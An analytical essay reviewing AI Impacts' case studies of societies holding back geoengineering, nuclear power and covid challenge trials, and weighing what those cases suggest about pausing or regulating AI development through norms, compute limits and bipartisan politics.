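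In *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Heninger's colleague Rick Korzekwa (2023) is not surprised that nobody has used the technology yet. It acts within months or years, and global warming is not yet very costly, so governments can wait. But he points out that this does not explain the lack of research.

#### Geoengineering in 2026

Money for research is now much easier to find. The British public agency ARIA has a £56.8 million programme on climate cooling and spends part of it on governance because there is still no agreement on who would decide whether to use the technology (ARIA, *Who decides?*, 2026). Geoengineering Monitor, a group that opposes the technology, lists new funding for 2025 totalling about €127 million in *Geoengineering the Stratosphere*. About €50 million of this went to Stardust Solutions, a US-Israeli company. Stardust has raised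 $75 million and hopes to sell to governments (Young, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, 2026).

Opposition has also spread from scientists and campaigners to elected politicians. Many US state legislatures considered bills against geoengineering between 2024 and 2026, and Tennessee and Florida have banned its use, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026).

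The *SAI Research Roadmap* from Reflective, a group that supports such research, sets out three phases before any monitored cooling could begin, the second of which includes small outdoor experiments. Even with full support, the phases would take 10 to 22 years and cost between about $370 million and $1.4 billion if they ran one after another. Research described in the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) suggests that a lone actor is unlikely to skip these steps. Societies have thus largely dropped the taboo on researching the technology but still refrain from using it.

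### Nuclear power

Nuclear power, unlike geoengineering, allows a comparison between countries that resisted it and countries that embraced it. In the nuclear instalment of AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger describes France as not resisting at all. After the 1973 oil crisis, its government adopted a plan, without public or parliamentary debate, to get most of the country's electricity from reactors. Protests followed but achieved little, and by 2023 nuclear power supplied about 70% of French electricity.

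In a 1987 Italian referendum, held after the Chernobyl disaster, 70–80% of voters took the anti-nuclear side, and by 1990 the country had closed all four of its nuclear plants. A later government planned new ones, but 94% of voters rejected them in 2011, soon after the Fukushima accident in Japan. Fukushima also led Angela Merkel's government to order the closure of every German reactor. Germany's anti-nuclear movement had begun with local opposition to a plant at Wyhl and had grown to include a political party, the Greens.

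American opponents of nuclear power won local fights, starting with a cancelled plant at Bodega Bay in California in 1964, but they never won a national vote. High costs held the technology back nationally. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept adding safety rules, and sometimes changed them partway through a plant's construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, which Korzekwa rounds to ten. Heninger found only two new reactors in the country, as of 2023, on which work had begun after 1978, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia.

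#### The learning curve

Most technologies become cheaper as manufacturers produce more of them. The usual formula is a power law:

cost per kilowatt = A × Q^(−b)

Here Q is the total capacity built so far, and A and b are constants. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so if b is 0.32, every doubling cuts the cost by about 20%. Wind and solar power have followed this pattern. Korzekwa, drawing on a 2017 analysis by Peter Lang, reports that nuclear power also followed it until about 1970. Costs then rose as countries built more, steeply in the United States and much more gradually in France. Korzekwa blames regulation and public opposition, and argues that they did lasting damage. With fewer plants and fewer small design experiments, engineers had less chance to learn how to build cheaply and safely, and high costs then discouraged new orders.

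The cause of the rise is disputed. Heninger is unsure why American regulation became so expensive. The commission may have had no incentive to care whether anyone built new plants, or activists may have used the rules to slow construction. Other explanations put more weight on the industry. American utilities ordered many different designs, so builders seldom repeated the same job. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly after 1973, and high interest rates made long projects much more expensive. However, interest cannot explain a rise in the "overnight" cost, which excludes interest.

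South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of what they cost in the United States, so the technology does not have to be that expensive. But costs also rose in France, where the government wanted reactors and protesters mostly lost, so public opposition probably does not account for the whole increase.

#### What the restraint cost

To estimate the American loss, Heninger imagined moving 20% of the country's electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year, from coal to nuclear power. If nuclear power were $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper, this would save $16 billion a year, or about 4% of what Americans spend on electricity.

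The $20 depends on what nuclear power would cost under different rules. Heninger started from a high estimate of $150 per megawatt-hour, assumed that construction accounts for 80% of it, and reduced that part to the South Korean level:

0.2 × $150 + 0.8 × $150 / 4 = $60

His range for coal was $70–160, so a gap of $20 is reasonable. But natural gas cost only $40–70, which leaves almost no saving. Coal's share of American electricity had already fallen to about 20% by 2022, so saving the full $16 billion would require replacing all of it.

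The health gains are larger and less sensitive to prices. Heninger uses estimates of 25 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal, mostly from air pollution, and 0.03 for nuclear power. On those figures, replacing coal would prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year and $30 billion of climate damage. Replacing gas instead would prevent about 2,000 deaths and $20 billion of damage. A power company could not collect most of this value, because it goes to people who breathe cleaner air and live in a cooler climate. Korzekwa considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation, since it is often unclear who was tempted.

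The German estimate is firmer because it comes from a detailed study of actual closures. Shutting half of the country's plants added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. In return, Germany avoided waste and accident risks worth $0.2 billion a year. The Italian estimate is the weakest because it rests on a pro-nuclear government's claim in 2008 that abandoning nuclear power had cost more than €50 billion. Heninger converts this to €1.8 billion a year, but €50 billion spread over the 21 years between the referendum and 2008 is about €2.4 billion a year.

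#### Closures and reversals since 2023

Germany closed its last nuclear power reactors in April 2023, and Taiwan closed its last one in May 2025. Elsewhere the restraint has weakened. Belgium's parliament repealed the country's 2003 phase-out law in May 2025, and Italy's government approved a bill that year to allow nuclear power again. In the United States, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

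A parliament can lift a ban quickly, but the nuclear industry takes much longer to regain the experience it has lost. The two new Vogtle reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than twice their original budget.

### Human challenge trials

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers, for example to find out whether a vaccine protects them. In a phase three trial, the usual final test of a vaccine, researchers give tens of thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and then wait for enough of them to catch the disease. A challenge trial needs far fewer people, and researchers don't have to wait for chance infections.

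Heninger thinks challenge trials are rare mainly because of ethics review. The United States created institutional review boards in 1974, after public anger over the Tuskegee study, in which doctors had withheld treatment from men with syphilis. People blame a board if a volunteer dies in a trial it approved, but not if others die while waiting for a vaccine. AI Impacts calls this asymmetric justice. It makes boards cautious, but it did not amount to a ban. Korzekwa cites at least 60 challenge trials worldwide between 1970 and 2018, covering 25 pathogens.

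#### The first covid trial

Researchers proposed challenge trials for covid in March 2020. The first volunteers received the virus in March 2021 at the Royal Free Hospital in London (Rosenheck 2022, *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*). By then American and British regulators had authorised several vaccines.

The Imperial College London team exposed 36 screened volunteers to the virus, according to National Geographic's *Young adults are volunteering to get COVID-19*. All were healthy adults under 30, and each received a small dose as drops in the nose. The team left two out of the main analysis because they turned out to have antibodies already. Eighteen of the other 34 became infected. Their virus levels peaked about five days after exposure, 16 had mild to moderate symptoms, and nobody became seriously ill. The trial was meant only to find a dose that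 would infect people safely, which has to be done before a vaccine can be tested this way.

#### How much time was lost

Heninger's covid estimate is the largest of the three for a single episode. AI Impacts puts the losses from not using challenge trials at $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives. Korzekwa writes more cautiously that the trials might have made vaccines available over a month earlier. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites an estimate of one to eight months.

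Even a one-month saving is doubtful. Pfizer and Moderna began enrolling volunteers for their phase three trials on 27 July 2020, announced results in November and received US authorisation in December. To finish sooner, a challenge trial would have needed a suitable strain of the virus, a safe dose and ethics approval by about the summer. Estimates of the preparation time ranged from a few months to more than a year, and the British team took about a year. Rosenheck concludes that for the first vaccines a conventional trial could start and finish sooner and would give better evidence of safety. The US government's vaccine programme spent over $18 billion and started manufacturing before the results were known, which removed much of the delay that challenge trials could have avoided. The virus was also spreading so widely that volunteers in the conventional trials soon caught it by chance.

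*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of Clinical Trial Designs for COVID-19 Vaccine Candidates* (Berry, Berry and colleagues, 2020) compared trial designs under 504 combinations of assumptions. Challenge trials performed better when researchers could set them up quickly or the epidemic spread slowly, and neither was true in late 2020. The ethicist Alex London, quoted in *Vaccine Challenge Trials Present Ethical Issues to IRBs, HRPPs*, doubted that they would save any time, because older and sicker people would still need a separate safety assessment.

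Heninger's defenders can answer that the year of preparation was partly a result of the caution he was criticising. If a system for challenge trials had been ready before the pandemic, the first vaccines might have arrived sooner. The trials would also have been more valuable if those vaccines had failed. But his figures also depend on factories producing doses earlier, since earlier approval saves few lives without doses to give. For the vaccines that were used, the delay was probably short, and there may have been none.

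It is also unclear whether ethics boards stopped the trials. British regulators approved trials in Britain. The US National Institutes of Health and Johnson & Johnson both made strains of the virus and planned trials, but did not run them during the pandemic. Most of the people involved no longer saw a reason for a trial once effective vaccines existed. Researchers still use the method for other diseases. In 2025 Josh Morrison, who founded the campaign group 1Day Sooner, described letting researchers infect him with *E. coli*.

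### Who held them back, and for how long

| Technology | Who restrained it | Reach | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Climate scientists, funders and campaign groups, joined recently by some US states | Worldwide | The taboo on papers ended around 2006; no country has yet used the technology |
| Nuclear power | Voters and governments in Italy and Germany, regulators in the United States | Country by country | In Italy since 1987; in Belgium the phase-out law lasted 22 years |
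| Challenge trials | Review boards, and for covid also the companies and agencies developing vaccines | Many countries, through shared ethical norms | Caution since the 1970s, but never a complete halt; about a year for covid |

The reach of each restraint depended largely on who imposed it. Climate scientists belong to an international community, so their disapproval affected research almost everywhere. National governments make their own decisions about power stations, so Italy's referendum had no force in France.

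Of the three technologies, societies have held back geoengineering the longest without interruption, since no country has tried it in the half-century since scientists first proposed aerosol injection. It has also been the easiest to forgo, because most of its benefit lies decades ahead, whereas Italy and Germany gave up electricity that their nuclear plants were already producing.

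## What the cases suggest about restraining AI

Two people at AI Impacts, Korzekwa and Heninger, drew lessons for AI from these cases, and Heninger is the more optimistic. Korzekwa's April 2023 summary relies on Heninger's research but includes Korzekwa's own views, and he warns that Heninger may not share all of them. He also says he is less confident than his writing sounds. Heninger gave his opinions in two 2023 posts, *My Current Thoughts on the AI Strategic Landscape* and AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*.

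### Why Heninger wants to slow AI

Heninger is an unusual advocate of restraint because he thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely. He put the chance at maybe 3%, which he called a gut feeling. In 2023 he expected AI to become widespread without changing most people's lives much. He thought progress was about as likely to stop completely as to affect the productivity statistics, partly because he doubted that anyone can build a general AI.

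Heninger supports slowing AI anyway. Even a 1% chance of killing everyone means 80 million expected deaths, and he thinks this understates the problem, since humanity could recover from losing 1% of its people but not from extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the existential risk from nuclear weapons at about 0.1%. Heninger would treat AI like any other technology with a risk between 0.1% and 10%, which means strict rules, slow development and perhaps an outright ban.

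In *My Current Thoughts on the AI Strategic Landscape*, Heninger also thought a pause would give up little, because his reasons for doubting a catastrophe made him doubt the promised benefits too. This argument has held up less well than the rest of the piece. AI has become far more capable since 2023, so a pause would now give up more than he assumed. But the same progress undermines his reasons for putting the risk of catastrophe as low as 3%.

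Heninger writes that "governance doesn't feel that hard" if the aim is only to slow or stop AI. Nobody knows how to write rules that permit all the good research and block all the dangerous research, but rules that hold back both are easier to write. He notes that countries often copy each other's policies without much pressure, as they did with medical ethics and geoengineering. He therefore thinks coordinating the whole world is probably not much harder than coordinating two or three countries.

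### Whether a ban would need a world government

Some writers fear that a long halt to AI would be a disaster. Scott Alexander, who put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, thought a world without AI would more likely than not end in mass death or severe decline within a century. Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett worried about enforcement. Research might move to countries with weaker rules, and better algorithms might eventually let someone build AGI on a personal computer. Barnett concluded that an indefinite pause would probably require a worldwide police state.

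Heninger answers by imagining someone in 1978 who learned that the United States would build no new nuclear plants until 2023. (He admits that this is not quite accurate, since a plant begun in 1973 opened in 2016.) They might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or an Orwellian state. Instead, one regulator kept tightening its rules until new plants were no longer profitable, while the rest of the economy kept growing. Heninger thinks the same could happen to AI. He considers Alexander's other dangers, such as engineered diseases and economic stagnation, real but nowhere near 50% likely to ruin the world.

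Heninger has several replies to the worry that restricted AI research would move abroad. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and a cluster destroyed by regulation usually doesn't reappear elsewhere. Russia and China relaxed their rules and approved covid vaccines before Western countries did, but those vaccines were less effective. Copying an existing technology is much easier than inventing one, so he expects rules against innovation to work better than rules against the spread of existing technology. American law also reaches far beyond the country's borders. The cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried moved himself and his business to the Bahamas but still faced trial in the United States.

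These replies only partly apply to AI. China already has leading AI developers, who would remain after a crackdown in California. Heninger also observed that capabilities in the best private models soon appeared in models that anyone could download, and a rule against innovation cannot recall models that have already been released.

His answer on enforcement depends on hardware. Training a leading model takes a lot of computing power, and at several stages of the supply chain only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, relies on the same facts. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how such a regime could work. Governments would limit the computing power used in training, move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track chip production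 so that new chips went only there. People could keep using existing models.

This is far from a police state, but it is stricter than most industrial regulation because it restricts research that would make AI more capable or help developers evade the limits. *The Closing Window*'s plan would have to extend monitoring to small clusters if those could run catastrophically dangerous models. Barnett's fear becomes more realistic the less hardware a dangerous system needs. Heninger accepts that enforcement would be harder if such a system needed only a laptop. He expects algorithms to improve much more slowly during a long pause, as money and talented people move to other industries, but this assumes the pause has already begun to work.

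Heninger and Barnett disagree more about a 1,000-year pause than a 50-year one. Barnett thinks existing institutions might sustain a pause for 50 years, about as long as most of Heninger's historical examples have lasted. Heninger argues that no institution survives for 1,000 years unless it persuades each new generation that it is worth keeping, and he doubts that a police state would do this better than ordinary regulation. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* pointed out that even in a 50-year pause, most of the people they love would die of old age.

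### How the restraints worked

Korzekwa most expects one lesson to apply to AI, which is that social norms can hold back a technology, especially when enforceable rules support them. He thinks that if Pfizer had defied regulators and medical ethics by infecting volunteers with covid, then beyond any fine, it would have lost its standing in medicine and might not have survived as a company. He wanted people to see building AI in defiance of regulations as equally villainous, but in 2023 they did not.

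Such a norm needs a clear line, and AI makes it hard to draw one. A nuclear power plant is easy to detect soon after construction starts, whereas a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine. Lawmakers have tried to draw the line at a certain amount of computing power or money. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) explains that one bill's $100 million threshold would go out of date because, as chips become cheaper, a developer can train the same model for less and escape the law. Cheaper chips don't weaken a limit on computing power, but better algorithms do, since they can produce an equally capable model with less computation. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring more ordinary businesses under the law.

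Korzekwa's second lesson is that scientists have unusual influence over a technology early in its development. Scientific communities are small, and policymakers tend to defer to what looks like their official view. The taboo on geoengineering worked while hardly anyone was studying it. AI already has a huge literature and many people who have built careers on it, so Korzekwa doubts a taboo would work the same way.

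Acting early does not guarantee success either. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Katja Grace studied the physicist Leo Szilard, who urged his colleagues to keep fission research secret before anyone had built a bomb. Grace found that his success was limited or ambiguous at best.

Accidents and scandals can shape opinion for decades. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and critics of challenge trials still cite Tuskegee. Korzekwa suggests that these events may have changed the course of the technologies, or may be memorable examples for people who already had other objections, or both. The public's reaction is hard to steer. He thinks Chernobyl was a good argument for designing reactors responsibly, but many people took it as a reason to abolish them. An AI accident could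 likewise lead to a ban on something harmless while more dangerous work continued.

The fourth mechanism is the loss of practical experience when a technology goes unused, as happened with nuclear power. Heninger notes that countries still build reactors to designs from before 1970. Korzekwa is very unsure whether this would happen with AI, because a company might be able to develop a dangerous system without selling it. It could test the model internally, and the line between testing and deployment is blurry. A ban on sales would still cut off the income that pays for training. But if regulators allowed companies to sell systems they had shown to be safe, those sales could pay for the development of more dangerous ones.

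Regulators tend to be cautious because people blame them for harm but rarely for delay. Korzekwa suggests considering boards for AI modelled on the ethics boards that review medical research. A board can judge each project individually, so lawmakers don't need a perfect definition of dangerous training. But regulators stay cautious only as long as politicians tolerate it. The American deadline for decisions on new reactors shows that a president can press a regulator to hurry, and a government that sees AI as a race would have a strong reason to do so.

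Even if all five mechanisms worked as well for AI as they did for nuclear power, that might not be enough. The harm from most technologies grows with the amount in use. Someone worried about nuclear waste will think two plants about twice as bad as one, so stopping half of them achieves about half the goal. With AI, a single powerful system might endanger everyone. Suppose that 100 groups want to build such a system, that regulators stop 95 of them, and that each remaining project has an independent 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then

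1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a success rate that would be impressive for nuclear power could be a failure for AI.

### How strong the temptation was

The three cases are evidence of restraint only if someone was strongly tempted. Korzekwa says it is unclear whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, because much of the value would have gone to the public. Pfizer and Moderna, for example, might have gained little from finishing their vaccines two months sooner, since demand would still have been there later. He does note that drug companies spend billions of dollars a year on trials, so they would profit from cheaper ones, and that some public agencies exist to improve health and reduce costs. But the benefit to any one actor was much smaller than the headline figures.

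The rewards from AI go more directly to the companies that build it. Korzekwa cited Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI as a sign of what companies expected, and put annual funding for AI at around $100 billion worldwide. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026. The two totals are not directly comparable because not all of this spending is for AI, but if only half of it were, the four companies would be spending more than three times Korzekwa's figure.

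*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers the effects of AI that could raise economic output tenfold. Few if any past technologies have offered so much. The closest parallels are early farming and the machines of the Industrial Revolution, and England failed to do much to slow the spread of its industrial technology abroad. The paper concludes that regulation might delay AI's economic effects, but gives no good reason to expect a delay of several decades. Heninger's distinction between invention and copying weakens the English example, since the machines already existed, but the distinction does not help much with AI models that also already exist.

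Heninger's other reply is that governments don't know that AI will deliver such gains, only that someone is promising them, as promoters of other technologies have done. In the LessWrong discussion of *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, one commenter objected that governments had already made AI central to their national strategies, and that a company could train a model within a year and recover its costs a few years later, much sooner than with a reactor. Someone pointed out in reply that Britain's main strategy document mentioned AI 15 times, "nuclear" 43 times and "cyber" 45 times, and suggested that policymakers might expect AI to add one percentage point to annual growth, but not 20. That was a reasonable reading of governments in 2023, but the sums that companies now spend make it harder for any government to treat AI as one promising industry among many.

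Calls for restraint have also grown. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Korzekwa thought this kind of pressure from inside a field had mattered for geoengineering, though it came much later in AI's development. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would also pause advanced AI development.

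Opponents object to mild proposals as well as severe ones. The magazine Reason argued in November 2026 that the Sanders bill would criminalise AI systems already in use, which is another example of the problem of drawing a line. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, opposes a general pause but proposed outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called that plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

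### How environmentalism became partisan

Sanders and Casar both caucus with the Democrats in Congress, and Heninger has written about what can happen when a cause becomes tied to one party. In his 2024 report on American environmentalism, summarised on LessWrong as *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, he argues that the partisan divide over the issue was avoidable.

The polling he collected in AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* shows a large partisan division over the environment. In 2023 the Pew Research Center asked Americans which of 21 issues should be a top priority for the government. Democrats and Republicans differed by 47 percentage points on protecting the environment and by 46 on climate change, about ten points more than on any other issue. A 2021 Pew survey of 17 rich countries found no significant partisan gap in seven of them, including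 Britain, France and Japan. The American gap was almost twice as large as any other country's.

The partisan gap on environmental spending is also fairly new. In the late 1970s Democrats were about ten points more likely than Republicans to say the government spent too little on the environment. Republican support for more spending then rose faster, and by 1990 more than 70% of each party wanted more. Over the next 20 years support fell sharply among Republicans and barely changed among Democrats.

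Heninger blames particular decisions. Environmentalists and climate scientists allied themselves with Democrats, especially Al Gore, and neglected Republicans who were still willing to listen. Opponents then rallied against two badly designed proposals: a 1993 energy tax that exempted favoured industries, and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty whose terms the Senate had already unanimously rejected. He thinks fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks deserve more blame, but he focuses on environmentalists because activists can control only their own choices.

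In *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?*, published by AI Impacts, Heninger finds that the partisan split did not help the movement. Congress passed far more major environmental laws from the 1960s to the 1980s than before or since. The Senate unanimously ratified four environmental treaties in the 1970s and 1980s, but refused to ratify four that the United States signed between 1989 and 2001. Presidents also reversed each other's decisions. Obama negotiated the Paris climate agreement, Trump withdrew from it and Biden rejoined. The number of new laws would probably have fallen somewhat anyway because Congress had already created the basic framework, but Heninger tried to allow for this by also counting major amendments.

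Heninger thinks the AI safety movement is about where environmentalism was in the 1960s, with broad but uncertain public support. AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* urges the movement to build alliances in both parties, avoid taking positions on unrelated issues, and not propose flawed laws that are likely to lose. He cautions that learning too much from a single movement is risky.

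*A Review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan*, written in the style of a referee's report, would have rejected Heninger's study. The reviewer accepts that the partisan split occurred but finds little evidence that environmentalists caused it, or that Republicans would have responded if environmentalists had approached them. Heninger argues mostly by eliminating other explanations, which is a weak method when historical events have so many possible causes. The reviewer suggests that conflict was inevitable once environmental policies threatened fossil fuel companies' profits. Britain is a partial counterexample, since it has large oil companies but no significant partisan gap.

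If the reviewer is right, friendly relations with both parties might last only until a proposed law would cost AI companies a lot of money. Heninger's advice would still be sensible, because a law with support from both parties is more likely to survive a change of government. But following it might not prevent a partisan split.

### How much three cases can show

AI Impacts chose geoengineering, nuclear power and challenge trials because people had held them back. The cases can therefore show that restraint is possible and suggest how it works, but they cannot show how often it succeeds. Measuring that would require a list of all attempts, including failures. One commenter on *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* complained that Heninger's longer list of examples left out failed bans, and observed that these tend to involve things people can make or do secretly with few resources.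 Alcohol under American Prohibition is one example.

Some of Heninger's cases had mixed results. About ten countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could have built them. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons but kept developing them in secret. This matters for AI because software is easier to hide than a reactor.

Historians also cannot rerun events to see what would have happened without a particular decision. Hatz notes this problem in the literature on AI and nuclear technology, along with the difficulty of drawing conclusions from a single case. Comparing countries within a case helps a little. France and Italy had access to the same reactors but made opposite choices, so the technology alone cannot explain the difference. No similar comparison is possible for geoengineering because the restraint was worldwide.

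Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful even when the two technologies are very different. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. This is a reason to avoid AI agreements that lock in one country's lead, even though chips are very different from uranium. Her review covers only nuclear comparisons, but the same reasoning applies to Heninger's cases.

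*AI is (not) the new* (2026) recommends identifying the exact properties that a comparison depends on, because a loose analogy can lead governments to apply an old solution to a different problem. One such property of nuclear power is that its large construction sites are easy to see. AI shares it only while training requires large data centres. Another commenter on Heninger's post raised a possible change that could make restraint easier instead. If cheap AI makes surveillance much easier, governments could enforce bans that were once unenforceable, and the history of failed bans would also become a poor guide.
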